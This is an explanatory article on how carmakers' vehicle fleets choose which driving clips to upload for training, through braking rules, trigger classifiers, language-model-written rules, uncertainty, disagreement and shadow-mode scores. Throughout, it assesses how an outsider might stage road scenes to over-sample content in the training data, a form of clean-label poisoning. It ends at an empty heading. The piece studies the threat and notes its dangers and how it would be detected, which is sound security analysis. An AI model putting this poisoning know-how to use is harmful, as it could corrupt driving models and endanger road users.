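# Staging road scenes to exploit the upload triggers of self-driving fleets

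## How vehicle fleets decide which driving clips to keep

Carmakers train driving software on recordings from cars they have already sold. The sensors on those cars (cameras, radar, and on some models lidar, which measures distance with laser light) collect far more data than a maker can transmit or store. Software on the car therefore discards most of it and keeps a short clip only when a rule called an upload trigger is met, such as when the driver brakes hard or a camera detects a deer. The car sends these clips to the maker, which labels them, retrains its driving model on them and sends the new version back to the cars. Companies call this cycle a "data engine" or "data flywheel"; a plainer name is the fleet data loop.

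Upload triggers respond to events on public roads, some of which outsiders can cause. Someone who knew or guessed the trigger rules might stage a scene for passing cars to record, making that kind of scene more common in the training data than in ordinary traffic. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack, and no published experiment has followed one from the road to a retrained model. The available evidence consists of makers' accounts of their fleets and laboratory attacks on image classifiers (models that sort pictures into categories), so conclusions about cars have to be inferred.

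### Why fleets discard most driving

Tesla's cars together produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, Teslarati reported. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, said in his conference talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that this is more than Tesla could ever store on its clusters. Each car has seven or eight five-megapixel cameras, and a random sample of what they film would be mostly "boring highway driving". Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, spoke of tens or hundreds of petabytes of data in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

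A maker pays to store each clip, send it over a network, and have a person or program label it with the information a model learns from, such as where the other cars are, where the lane runs and what colour the traffic light was. Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026), in *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, argue from these costs for selecting clips on the vehicle. A maker that filters only after recording has already paid to store the uninteresting footage.

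Repetition can also hurt the model. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) notes that many near-identical examples encourage overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. The paper suggests judging a dataset by its relevance, balance and diversity, and by how similar its examples are. Raw driving data does badly on most of these criteria because common situations far outnumber the rare ones that matter for safety.

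Engineers use upload triggers to over-sample certain kinds of scenes, so that those scenes make up a larger share of the fleet's dataset than of actual driving.

### One clip, from the road to the next model

Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, described how its vehicles select driving data to upload at a public event in December 2025. Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap* is a machine transcript of the presentation. A neural network on the car turns the sensor input into a running description of other road users, free space, lane lines and trajectories the car could take. A second program, the data recorder, checks that description against the upload triggers that engineers have loaded. James Philbin, who heads autonomy at the company, gave large animals, jaywalking pedestrians and drivers who run red lights as examples of triggers. If a large animal steps into the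 road ahead of a customer's Rivian and matches a trigger, the recorder saves all the sensor data from before and after the event, then tags, compresses and uploads it.

Engineers can push new upload triggers separately from ordinary software updates, so the fleet can start collecting more clips of a particular event almost immediately.

Once the clip is on Rivian's servers, it is immediately available for training, testing or replay in a simulator. Rivian uses large models, which would run too slowly on a car, to label what Philbin called the "vast majority" of the training data. Rivian describes the same order in its written summary, with clips arriving already tagged and software then sorting and labelling them. If these accounts are accurate, an odd but genuine scene could enter the training set before any person looks at it.

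Other designs screen clips more than once. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Chen and Yang, 2023) describes a loop in which the car screens clips first, then larger, slower programs screen the new clips while they are in temporary storage. One program searches for scenarios that match a query, another groups similar clips and picks out those far from any group, and a third runs the driving software on the clip step by step and looks for anomalies in its output. In such a loop, firing an upload trigger gets a clip through only the first screening.

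The next step is retraining, in which Rivian's large driving model does more than copy its recordings. Philbin gave the example of a car approaching a stop sign. The model, which Rivian trains off the vehicle, generates several possible trajectories for the recorded approach. In the most humanlike one, the car slows almost to a halt and then rolls through; Philbin admitted that a lot of Rivian's data is "kind of like that". In another, the car stops too early. A ranking program scores the trajectories against the rules of the road and gives the highest rank to the one that stops behind the line. Training then pushes the model towards that trajectory. The model therefore learns much of how to handle a recorded situation from the ranking. This is an obstacle for anyone hoping to teach a car bad habits by example, but it seems a smaller one for somebody who only wants certain situations to turn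 up more often in the training data.

Engineers then distil the large model by training a smaller one, which fits on the car's computer, to imitate it. A simulator runs the new version through millions of miles of recorded scenarios. Before a release, Rivian can also run the new version in the background on customers' cars, where it controls nothing, and compare its performance with that of the human driver and the previous version. Rivian calls this apprentice mode, though the general term is shadow mode. If the results are good enough, the update ships and the updated cars keep recording.

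### What an upload trigger checks

Reis and colleagues, who work at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, divide the rules into two families according to what goes into them. A data-intrinsic trigger takes the new recording and nothing else, and returns yes or no. In their notation it is a function

T_I : Ω → {true, false},

where Ω is the set of possible recordings. Three types belong to this family.

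The rule-based type applies a logical condition to raw signals. Bally and colleagues' simple "Brake + Dark" rule, for example, fires when the accelerometer registers braking and the average brightness of the front camera's image is low. The semantic type looks for things a person could name. Bally and colleagues ran an object detector on each camera frame and kept the frame if the detector found a target, such as a person or a bicycle, with enough confidence. They ran both rules on a small, low-cost embedded computer. The error-based type fires when events differ from the software's prediction. In shadow mode, for example, the car keeps the clip if the driver brakes when the software running in the background would have carried on.

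The second family looks beyond the clip. A dataset-specific trigger also takes in the data that the maker already holds, D, and returns a score:

T_D : D × Ω → ℝ.

The central technique is anomaly detection, which scores recordings by how much they differ from those already in the collection. If a vehicle maker has forty thousand clips of cyclists in sunshine and a dozen of cyclists in snow, a new clip of a cyclist in snow should score high, and another in sunshine close to zero. This is one of several selection scores, such as uncertainty or novelty, that a collector can use to rank examples.

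Reis and colleagues point out that many dataset-specific rules, the second family, have their definition of "normal" set from the dataset during development and then stay fixed on the car. To change them, the maker must collect and label new data, retrain and redeploy. Until then, they act on live driving much as data-intrinsic rules do, and the hundredth recording of a scene scores the same as the first. This removes a good part of the protection that dataset-specific rules seem to offer, since a scene should lose value as copies of it accumulate, making these rules much harder to exploit.

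Their proposed remedy is a closed loop. The system keeps a compact summary of the dataset so far, θ̂, and a target, θ*, that describes the dataset the maker wants. Each new clip k, reduced to its features z, gets the value

ψ[k] = V(θ̂[k−1], θ*, z[k]),

an estimate of how far the clip would close the gap between the two. The car keeps or discards the clip on the strength of that value, and the system updates θ̂ before the next clip arrives. If the dataset already has its fill of snowy cyclists, the next one is worth little. Reis and colleagues present this as the direction in which collection ought to move, and they leave its validation in real driving to future work. Their complaint about fixed rules is that they waste capacity on repeats. An attacker would value the same property, because a scene that fires a fixed rule once will probably fire it again for the next car along.

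### What other companies disclose

Upload triggers used to be written largely by hand. In 2021 Tesla's fleet ran 221 of them, all manually implemented, according to *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. Engineers deployed a model in shadow mode, watched its predictions, adjusted the upload triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained. Seven rounds of this produced a million ten-second videos, containing six billion labelled objects and totalling 1.5 petabytes. That is about 116 days of footage, less than a thousandth of the 500 years of driving the fleet produces in a day, though the comparison is loose because the 500-year figure dates from four years later.

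By October 2025, Elluswamy had listed three ways Tesla chooses data: explicit triggers, small neural networks aimed at specific scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what actually happened. All three closely fit the data-intrinsic family. The small networks resemble what a Tesla patent calls a trigger classifier, a small trained model that scores how closely a scene matches a type the maker wants. In the newest account, a June talk titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy again described mining the fleet for rare cases and adding them to a growing database, but he didn't explain the methods.

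Waymo looks for poor driving by its own robotaxis. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic that flags such driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the flagged events and trains on that, so again the model does not just imitate the recording. Because the Critic works on logs, much of this selection may happen after the drive and off the car, in which case the term "upload trigger" fits only loosely. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that feedback from riders and communities also points Waymo's engineers to events worth examining, so people outside the company already have an open way to influence what it examines.

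Wayve pools recordings from dash cams, vehicle fleets, manufacturers and robot operators. Kendall said that the company clusters them to find unusual experiences, looks for scenarios in which its system performs poorly, and steers training towards those. This resembles the second family of methods, since it selects clips by comparing them with an existing collection, but the selection seems to happen after the data reaches Wayve. The chipmaker Nvidia sells tools for this later stage, and its *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* advertises search and curation across petabytes of data.

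Figures from Chinese carmakers mostly show the scale of their data. XPeng's driving model trains on hundreds of millions of clips, according to ArenaEV's *How XPeng uses a $500 million budget to redefine autonomous EVs*. Li Auto's head of autonomous driving, Lang Xianpeng, argued in December 2025 that large-scale real-world data matters more than model architecture and credited a data loop of millions of vehicles, as Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder’s Criticism of VLA Model* reported. Neither statement explains what a car checks before it keeps a clip. Data loops are common across the industry, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists versions from Aurora, Momenta, Tesla and Rivian.

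Nearly all of this information comes from companies describing their own practices, often while selling something. It is decent evidence of the kinds of rules they use, but not of the thresholds or how often a given rule fires.

### What an outsider might do with a staged scene

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by influencing its training data. In the simplest version, the attacker adds wrongly labelled examples to the dataset. In clean-label poisoning, every example is labelled correctly, and the attacker influences the model only through the content or selection of the examples. Some attacks also add a backdoor pattern, a visual mark such as a sticker that causes the poisoned model to produce an output the attacker chose. Papers also call this mark a "trigger", but it acts on the finished model and is unrelated to an upload trigger, which acts on the car before any training.

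Active learning is a machine learning method in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples most worth labelling, and the model is trained on those. Huang and colleagues place this step in the cloud, where it selects from the database of uploaded clips. An attacker's staged scene must therefore satisfy this selection rule as well as the upload trigger.

This adversary is weak by the standards of that literature. They can only stage a scene, which means setting up a real event or arrangement of objects on the road so that passing vehicles record it. They cannot alter the car's software, the maker's stored data, the labels or the training code. An honest labeller will describe the scene correctly, since everything in it is real. If the attack works at all, it is clean-label poisoning through over-sampling.

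A hypothetical example shows why an attacker might target the upload trigger. If a kind of scene accounts for one in every million clips' worth of driving, and cars upload every instance of it but only one in ten thousand of all other clips, the scene makes up about 1% of uploads, roughly ten thousand times its share of driving. If staging makes the scene ten times as common, it still accounts for only one in a hundred thousand clips' worth of driving, but it makes up about 9% of uploads. The example doesn't show how much of that 9% would survive later screening, or whether the retrained model would behave any differently.

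Elluswamy unintentionally gave an argument against staging scenes for the fleet to record. Explaining why Tesla needs its fleet, he said of the rare cases it collects, "You can't stage this that easily". The positions and speeds of all the vehicles have to be right at the same time, which is very hard to arrange. He is surely correct about a car spinning into a barrier at motorway speed, which few outsiders could stage even once. His argument is much weaker for an unusual object standing still at the roadside. An attacker would be limited to these simpler scenes, and the attack would work only if upload triggers fire on them often enough, and enough of the clips pass selection, to change what the next model learns.

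## Triggers that fire on hard braking and on recognised objects

The simplest upload triggers respond to how the car moves. Volkswagen Group, whose brands include Audi, Škoda and Porsche, says its cars can send a recording when the emergency-brake assistant activates, when the driver brakes with full force, or when the car swerves suddenly to avoid something.

The programme started in Germany. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* (2024) named recent Volkswagen and Audi models as the first to take part, including the electric ID. family and the Audi Q6 e-tron. *Datenschutzbehörden im Austausch mit der Volkswagen AG über neuartige Datenverarbeitung in Kundenfahrzeugen* (2024), a notice from Bavaria's data-protection authority, BayLDA, pointed out that the group had previously taken such data only from specially marked development vehicles. The company and its regulators were still settling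 the exact list of situations at that point, so it may include more than the three public examples.

In January 2026 the group set out to extend the programme to about 40 European countries. Škoda's *Learning from data* (2026) says the extension starts with Volkswagen passenger cars, followed by Cupra, Škoda, Volkswagen's commercial vehicles, Audi and Porsche. Eckardt reports in *Volkswagen Optimizes ADAS and AD With Data From Real Traffic Situations* that the first stage began that January.

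Each transmission can include camera images of the surroundings, the objects the car's sensors detected, and the car's direction, speed and steering angle. Engineers also want information on weather, visibility and light. The programme's privacy policy, Volkswagen's *Datenschutzerklärung zur Entwicklung von Fahrsystemen zur Steigerung der allgemeinen Verkehrssicherheit*, also lists sound recordings and location.

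Customers must consent before their car sends anything, for example through a setting in their online profile, and can withdraw that consent at any time. This limits how many cars can upload. Someone at the roadside cannot tell which passing drivers have agreed, so an unknown share of the cars would upload nothing from a staged scene. People outside the car, including anyone staging a scene, do not have to agree to being recorded. For recordings of the surroundings, the policy relies on the company's "legitimate interest", a ground in European data-protection law that does not require consent. According to the policy, Volkswagen treats people only as objects in a traffic situation, such as a pedestrian at the right-hand edge of the road.

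Volvo Cars (2025) says that sensors in its new cars also record incidents such as emergency braking, sharp steering and manual intervention, and that its engineers turn the recordings into three-dimensional virtual scenes. The engineers can add or remove road users and change how traffic behaves, so one recorded incident can become many simulated ones. If somebody had staged the incident, this editing might well remove the behaviour they had arranged, but a sign or building in the background seems more likely to remain in every version.

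### How hard is hard braking?

A motion rule compares a measurement with a limit. In a simple version, the car keeps the clip if

a(t) > a* or |r(t)| > r*,

where a(t) is how quickly the car is losing speed at time t, r(t) is how quickly its steering angle is changing, and a* and r* are limits that the maker chooses. Volkswagen publishes neither limit. Related fields offer some figures for braking, though none of them comes with a matching figure for steering.

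*Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) reports that Google researchers used a threshold of 3 metres per second squared (m/s²) when they studied braking data from phones connected to cars. A car braking at that rate from 50 km/h stops in about 4.6 seconds and 32 metres. The vehicle-tracking company Azuga uses a much higher threshold. Its *Hard Core Braking* defines the event as a car travelling faster than 30 mph and losing more than 18 mph per second, which is about 8 m/s² and enough to stop from 50 km/h in under two seconds and 12 metres. Volkswagen's "full braking" is presumably closer to Azuga's figure. Google's threshold is used for road-safety research and Azuga's triggers a notification, so neither is known to determine what a carmaker trains on.

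If the deceleration limit is too low, the collection fills with ordinary driving. In May 2026, OICA and CLEPA, the industry bodies for carmakers and their suppliers, objected to using sudden deceleration as a recording trigger in heavy vehicles. Their paper, *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), called it an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive for recorders that have to hold data for several months. They were concerned with crash investigation, but a maker collecting training clips has the same reason to set the limit high.

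The braking limit for uploads can vary by location. Motive's *Smart Event Thresholds* describes a working rule for uploading dashcam video from commercial fleets. Motive divides the country into hexagons and sets a separate limit in each, based on how people there drive. Hard stops are common in the mountains of Colorado, so a truck has to brake harder there before the camera uploads anything. In principle, a rule like this would make repeated staging less effective, because enough staged stops in one hexagon would raise the limit there.

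*Systems and methods for remotely controlling data collection by a vehicle* (James and Olson, 2019), a patent from Toyota's research arm, describes a server that sends a car a request specifying which event to watch for and which data to keep. For emergency braking, the event is the driver pressing the brake pedal to a set depth and at a set rate. The car might then save its path, location and steering angle, what the lidar and radar detected nearby, and what the automated driving software was planning at the time. Toyota could pool such data from many cars to train a machine learning system.

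### What a hard stop costs and what it records

An outsider can set off a hard-braking trigger only by creating a situation that makes the driver or the emergency-brake assistant brake hard. Any such situation endangers the people in the car, those behind it, and often the person who caused the stop.

Arora and Li compared braking data with ten years of crash records from California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjusting for traffic volume, slope and road type. At one California freeway merge, hard braking was about 70 times as frequent as on the state's average freeway, and a crash happened every six weeks for a decade. Because the study compared stretches of road, it doesn't give the odds that a particular hard stop ends in a collision, but it suggests that staged braking is risky.

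Exploiting a motion rule also takes a lot of effort, because nearly every clip needs a new event. Suppose that one passing car in fifty is a suitable model whose owner has agreed to share data. An outsider would then have to make about fifty strangers brake hard to get one upload. A thousand clips would take about fifty thousand emergency stops, and police would notice long before that.

Braking records could expose the pattern too. In California, companies with permits for automated vehicles list individual braking events on the DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025). The form has fields for the date, time, vehicle, peak braking rate and position, with coordinates precise to about ten metres. It also has a field for the kind of object the software was reacting to, and one option is "no recognized object". A series of unexplained stops at the same spot would stand out in such a table.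 The form does not cover ordinary customers' cars, but a maker that receives location with each clip could compile the same table.

For somebody trying to influence training, the most useful property of a motion rule may be that it checks only pedal pressure or deceleration, while the resulting clip contains everything in view. Like Rivian's recorder, James and Olson's design also saves what came before the event, because the car keeps, for example, the previous minute in a short-term memory that it constantly overwrites. At 50 km/h a car covers more than 800 metres in a minute, so one hard stop could preserve footage of unrelated shopfronts, road signs and parked vehicles along that whole stretch.

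This must already happen by accident. An advertising board beside that Californian merge would appear in far more hard-braking clips than an identical board on a quiet road, because drivers keep braking next to it. The fleet would over-sample the board even though nobody had staged anything and the maker had only wanted examples of emergency stops. A model may or may not learn anything from this coincidence.

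### Tesla's design for recognising objects

Many scenes worth recording involve no sudden movement. A driver who spots a loose tyre early enough may steer gently around it, and a rule based on braking would miss the scene. Tesla's European patent EP 3850549, granted in May 2025, covers a way to find such objects. Its inventor, Andrej Karpathy, gives examples of scenes that a maker might want more of, including a tyre on the road, a bicycle on the back of a car, a tunnel exit, a shopping trolley and a cobbled street.

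*System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a process that starts outside the car. Engineers collect and label a small set of images, some with the wanted object and some without. A set of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples may be enough. The engineers then run each image through a copy of the cars' driving neural network, up to one of the inner layers, and record that layer's output.

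These numbers, called features, are a compressed description of the image. The final layer of a driving network keeps only what its task needs, such as the position of the lane lines. An inner layer holds more general information about what is in view. In one of Karpathy's examples, the final output has 32 numbers and the layer before it has 64. In another, the inner layer has 1,024.

The engineers then train a trigger classifier to use the images' features to tell the two groups apart. This can be a small neural network or a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The boundary can be defined by one weight for each feature and a number called the bias. Engineers add a threshold and any further conditions, pack everything into a small file and send it to the fleet over the air. As at Rivian, this needs no update to the driving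 software. Cars could start collecting images of cobbled streets within minutes.

On the road, the driving network computes the features anyway. The trigger classifier multiplies each by its weight, adds the results together and adds the bias:

s = w·f + b.

Here f is the list of features, w the list of weights, b the bias and s the score. In Karpathy's example, scores run from −1 (surely not the wanted scene) to 1 (surely the wanted scene). With a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.7 counts as a probable tunnel exit.

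Three invented features are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that the maker wants tyres lying on the road, and that the features measure how strongly the image contains a dark ring, car bodywork around it, and an object on open tarmac. (Features in a real network rarely have such tidy meanings.) Training has produced the weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.6) and the bias b = −0.16. A loose tyre gives f = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), so

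s = 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.70,

which passes. A tyre on a parked car gives f = (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). The ring is just as clear, but the bodywork pulls the score down to 0.17 and the car discards the image. A coil of black hose on the road gives f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.5) and scores 0.65. It passes, although it is not a tyre.

A score above the threshold may not be enough. Engineers can add conditions, joined by AND and OR, so that an image counts only at dusk, in snow, on a certain type of road, when the driver has just braked or when the steering angle exceeds a limit. A rule about objects can therefore include a rule about motion. The design also allows time limits between uploads, filters by location and requests for more footage from a place that several cars have reported. These all affect how many clips of one scene can accumulate.

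If the image qualifies, the car sends it with details such as the time, location, speed, braking, weather and score. The patent's first claim also covers the rest of the fleet data loop, through to the car receiving the updated network and driving with it.

Tesla first filed for a patent on this design in 2018, but a patent does not prove that any car uses the design. The small networks that Elluswamy mentioned in 2025 fit Karpathy's description well, but Elluswamy's remark does not show how closely today's software follows the patented design.

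### Why false matches are normal

Karpathy expects some mistakes like the coil of hose, where an image sent in as a tyre shows no tyre, and he expects staff to throw those images out quickly.

One cause is the small number of examples. A rule with 1,024 weights and a bias can usually split 1,000 images perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect result on the training images is weak evidence that the classifier has learned what a tyre looks like. Support vector machines reduce this problem by requiring a wide gap between the classes, and Karpathy also has engineers test the classifier on images kept out of training. Neither measure makes up for the many kinds of road debris missing from the image set.

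The problem is worse when the object is rare. A classifier might catch 90% of tyres and wrongly accept only one in a thousand other images. If one image in 100,000 shows a tyre, a million images include ten with tyres. The cars would upload nine of these and about a thousand images without tyres, so more than 99% of the uploads would be mistakes. Raising the threshold would remove many of the mistakes but also some of the tyres.

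These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the maker's own check matters so much. Karpathy describes two versions of this check, in which either a person or a larger, more accurate model confirms that the image shows the wanted scene. If an outsider fooled the car with a lookalike, the check would probably reject the clip. If someone put out a real tyre, the clip would pass either version because it shows what the maker asked for. This suggests that false matches are mostly a burden on the maker, and that staging scenes with real objects is the more serious threat.

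### What an outsider can do with a recognised object

An outsider can choose the object and its surroundings but cannot calculate the score, which depends on weights and features inside the car. The features also change whenever the maker retrains the driving network, and in some versions of the design the old trigger classifiers then expire and new ones replace them. An outsider also cannot tell which classifiers are active. In Karpathy's example, a car might store 50 to 100 of them and run only 20 to 40 at a time. But someone with a real shopping trolley can set off a trigger without knowing any weights if they guess correctly that the maker is currently looking for trolleys.

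An image that fires the trigger can also contain other content. The score is a single weighted sum of the features, so images that differ in many other ways can score the same. Karpathy also describes moving the classifier across the image to find small objects, in which case the match depends on one patch and the rest of the frame has even less effect. Reviewers later check whether the wanted object is present, and someone confirming a trolley has little reason to think about a poster behind it. If labellers then mark everything in the frame, they will correctly label the poster too. A maker could limit this by keeping only part of the recording, which the patent's wording allows.

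The danger of staging a scene depends on the object. A tyre in a traffic lane can kill someone, and leaving one there on purpose is a crime in many places. A bicycle on a car rack is legal and bothers nobody. Other objects fall in between, such as a trolley on the pavement, which might annoy a shopkeeper.

Staging a stationary object takes much less effort than staging hard braking because it doesn't need a new event for each clip. Every suitable car that passes is another chance of an upload for as long as the object stays in place. If one car in fifty is suitable, a street that carries 10,000 cars a day would offer 200 chances a day. Few passers-by would notice anything strange, but the carmaker would, because it would receive up to 200 pictures a day of the same object at the same location.

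### Upload triggers written in ordinary language

Training a classifier for every new request takes examples and time, so researchers have started to replace that step with written requests. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026), an engineer types a request such as "Find me pedestrians when its snowy" and a large language model turns it into a rule that runs on the vehicle.

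The language model does not write a free-form program. Reis and colleagues give it a small formal language, in which a rule is a combination of yes-or-no tests, called predicates:

T(s) = Ψ(P₁(s), …, Pₙ(s)).

Here s is the current situation, meaning everything the car has detected around it plus its own speed, steering and other signals. Each P is one test and Ψ is the logic that joins them. For the snowy pedestrians, P₁ checks whether a detector has found a person, P₂ checks whether the scene is snowy, and T is true only if both are. Other tests can count objects, compare colours or measure distances, which allows requests like "more than 5 cars" or a car less than five metres ahead. Each test runs ready-made code, so the language model only has to choose and connect the tests.

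Several earlier systems accept plain-language requests but search recordings after the drive. Reis and colleagues place the Mcity Data Engine (2025) in this group. Its "open vocabulary" data selection lets users name an object in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Like the query search in Huang and colleagues' loop, it can choose only among clips the car has already kept.

There is little evidence on how well the new rules work. Reis and colleagues tested three approaches on 35 labelled images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. Rules in the formal language found 66% of the images that matched a request, and ordinary program code written by the same language model found 76%. A model that handles both pictures and text, asked for a yes or no on each image, found 75% and had the highest F1 score, 0.67. F1 combines the share of matches found with the share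 of selected images that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With only 35 images, replacing a few could change the ranking.

The formal language did better than ordinary code on speed and consistency. The researchers had the model write every rule twice with different random settings and measured how similar the two texts were. The formal rules scored 0.97 out of 1, and the ordinary code scored 0.39. Engineers want this consistency so that they can check what a rule does before sending it to thousands of cars. It would also help an outsider, since a scene that satisfied one version of a rule would probably satisfy the next.

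Most mistakes come from the image-recognition models that the rules rely on. In the test these were YOLO, a widely used object detector, and CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. The formal language guarantees that a rule is well-formed, but if the detector mistakes a life-size photograph at a bus stop for a pedestrian, the rule will accept the detection. Missed objects would hurt an attacker, because a detector that overlooks a staged object in one car may also overlook it in the others, which all run the same model.

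Plain-language rules are the easiest of the three kinds for an outsider to understand. Nobody can work out a trigger classifier's purpose from its 1,024 weights, but anyone can understand a leaked request for red cars. Even without a leak, an ordinary person can guess what sort of scene would match such a request.

These rules also save content they were not written to find. Reis and colleagues' vehicle runs many rules at once, and a single match is enough to save the current data with a note of which rules fired. A rule about a red car and a rule about hard braking would therefore save the same kind of record, including whatever else the sensors had picked up at that moment. The maker can see from the note why the car kept the data, but the note does not separate the red car from its background.

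How hard a scene is to stage depends on the wording of the request. Having a person stand on a pavement is easy and safe, while getting a car to within five metres of another in moving traffic is dangerous. Each added condition makes staging harder, and some, such as snow, are beyond an outsider's control. The easiest requests are also poor targets because people and stop signs appear so often in recordings that a few hundred staged examples would barely change their share. An outsider would need a scene that is rare on the road, safe and easy to arrange, and on the maker's current list.

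## Triggers that fire on disagreement, uncertainty and novelty

Engineers can only write a trigger for a specific object, such as a loose tyre, if they think of it first. Makers also want scenes that nobody thought to list. To find them, researchers use selection scores that measure how badly the driving software handles a scene, or how little the scene resembles the data already collected. A car can upload scenes whose scores pass a threshold, or the maker can use the scores to rank clips it has already received, which is active learning. In both cases, an outsider has to guess what the model handles badly or what its training data lacks, rather than which objects are on a list.

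The move away from lists was under way by 2021. An earlier data recorder, the Smart Black Box, looked for four kinds of event (cut-ins, hard braking, conflicts and crashes) and valued each by its rarity:

v(ε) = −log₂ P(ε),

where P(ε) is the probability of event ε. An event that occurs in one frame out of 1,024 is worth 10, and one that occurs in every second frame is worth 1. When the memory was full, the recorder deleted the least valuable footage. Its designers had tried it only in a racing simulator. Feng, Yao and Atkins (2021), in *Smart Black Box 2.0*, argued that real traffic produces too many kinds of event for such a list. Their version scored dashcam video partly with a network that predicts where other road users will be, and took a wide spread in its predictions as a sign of something odd. The change also removed a weakness. The old values came from probabilities fixed in advance,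 so an event that somebody made common would have kept its rare-event value.

### How unsure is the model?

When a network classifies an object, it gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Prediction entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A network might have three classes for an object lying on the road. If it assigns a probability of 0.50 to plastic bag, 0.30 to dog and 0.20 to stone, the entropy is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. If it assigns 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.27 bits. A collector that ranks images by entropy would rank the first case higher.

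The same formula can also measure a planner's uncertainty about what to do. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner that chooses from 16,384 possible trajectories. One of the selection rules it compares picks the clips with the highest entropy over those trajectories, which can range from 0 to 14 bits.

A simpler score is the margin between the two likeliest classes,

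m = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎,

where a small margin means a close call. The bag that might be a dog has a margin of 0.20, and the confident image has one of 0.93. Entropy and margin don't always agree. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03 give an entropy of only 1.16 bits but a margin of 0.01, so this image would come first by margin and second by entropy.

Road scenes contain many objects, and *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a detector's uncertainty has to cover several regions of an image. Whether a frame is kept can depend on how the maker combines the uncertainties of those regions. If one object has an entropy of 1.49 bits and nine others have 0.27 each, the average is an unremarkable 0.39 or so, but the maximum is 1.49. Averaging would therefore dilute a single staged object on a busy street, while a rule that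 uses the maximum would keep the frame.

Anyone can guess what might confuse a camera, such as a statue or a van with people painted on its doors, but the score depends on hidden weights, as it does with a trigger classifier. An object that splits the network's probabilities between classes today may be assigned to one class with a probability of 0.96 after the next update. The score is also more useful for some networks than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that, when two types of network chose their own training examples by uncertainty, one clearly outperformed the other after they had labels for 45% of the data.

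Uncertainty scores also miss confident mistakes. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* notes that a model's confidence may be unreliable when it has learned from few labelled examples. A network trained without any images of hedgehogs might label one "stone" with a confidence of 0.96, and neither entropy nor margin would flag the image. An outsider who chose an object only because it was strange could easily pick one that no car uploads.

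### Disagreement among several models

A model can be unsure because the image is hopeless, like a sign too far away to read, or because it has seen too few examples of that kind of thing. More training data helps only with the second problem. Comparing several separately trained models is one way to tell them apart. A standard score is

D = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ),

where K is the number of models, pₖ is the set of probabilities from model k, and p̄ is their average. Suppose that two models must choose between a dog and a bag. If one gives the dog 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so D is 0.53. If both models give the dog 0.5, the average again has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each model, and D is zero.

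An unreadable sign tends to produce the second result, so visual clutter is a poor way to raise this score. A rare object in plain view is a better candidate, because models may differ widely on things their training data barely covers. Such an object is also the easiest for a person to put on a pavement, which is bad for the maker's security. However, the outsider would have to predict the behaviour of several hidden networks instead of one. Running several full networks multiplies the computing, so the score is easier to use on a maker's servers than in a car.

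### When the driver does something else

Shadow mode gives the maker a comparison with a human. According to Huang and colleagues, Tesla was the first company to propose it explicitly as a way of selecting data from mass-produced cars. The simplest measure of divergence is the average distance between the path that the software planned and the path that the driver took. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, write it as

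L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖τₜ − τₜ*‖,

where τₜ is the planned position at moment t, τₜ* is the driver's actual position, and T is the number of moments compared. Say that the software plans to carry straight on while the driver slows and steers around a stopped van. If the gap is 0.5 metres after one second, 1.5 after two and 3.0 after three, the divergence is 1.67 metres. Lu and colleagues' planner averaged about 0.7 metres when they trained it on all their data, so a car with a threshold of 1.5 metres would keep this clip. They computed the score afterwards, on recorded drives, but a car could do the same on the road once the driver has completed the manoeuvre. Nobody has to label anything first.

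A staged scene can make the driver and the software diverge in two ways. The driver may react when the software does not, but then the outsider has to disturb a driver, which carries much the same dangers as staged braking. Alternatively, the software may plan a reaction while the driver carries on. For example, a picture of a child on the back of a van might cause the software to plan an emergency stop that is never carried out, while people drive past normally.

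This second kind of scene would be far cheaper to stage, but it depends on finding a mistake that the current model makes. It could also cause harm, since a car that was driving itself might make the same mistake and brake. The driver's path in the recording shows that no stop was necessary, so every upload gives the maker material for correcting the mistake, and the trigger may stop firing after retraining.

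### How unusual is the scene?

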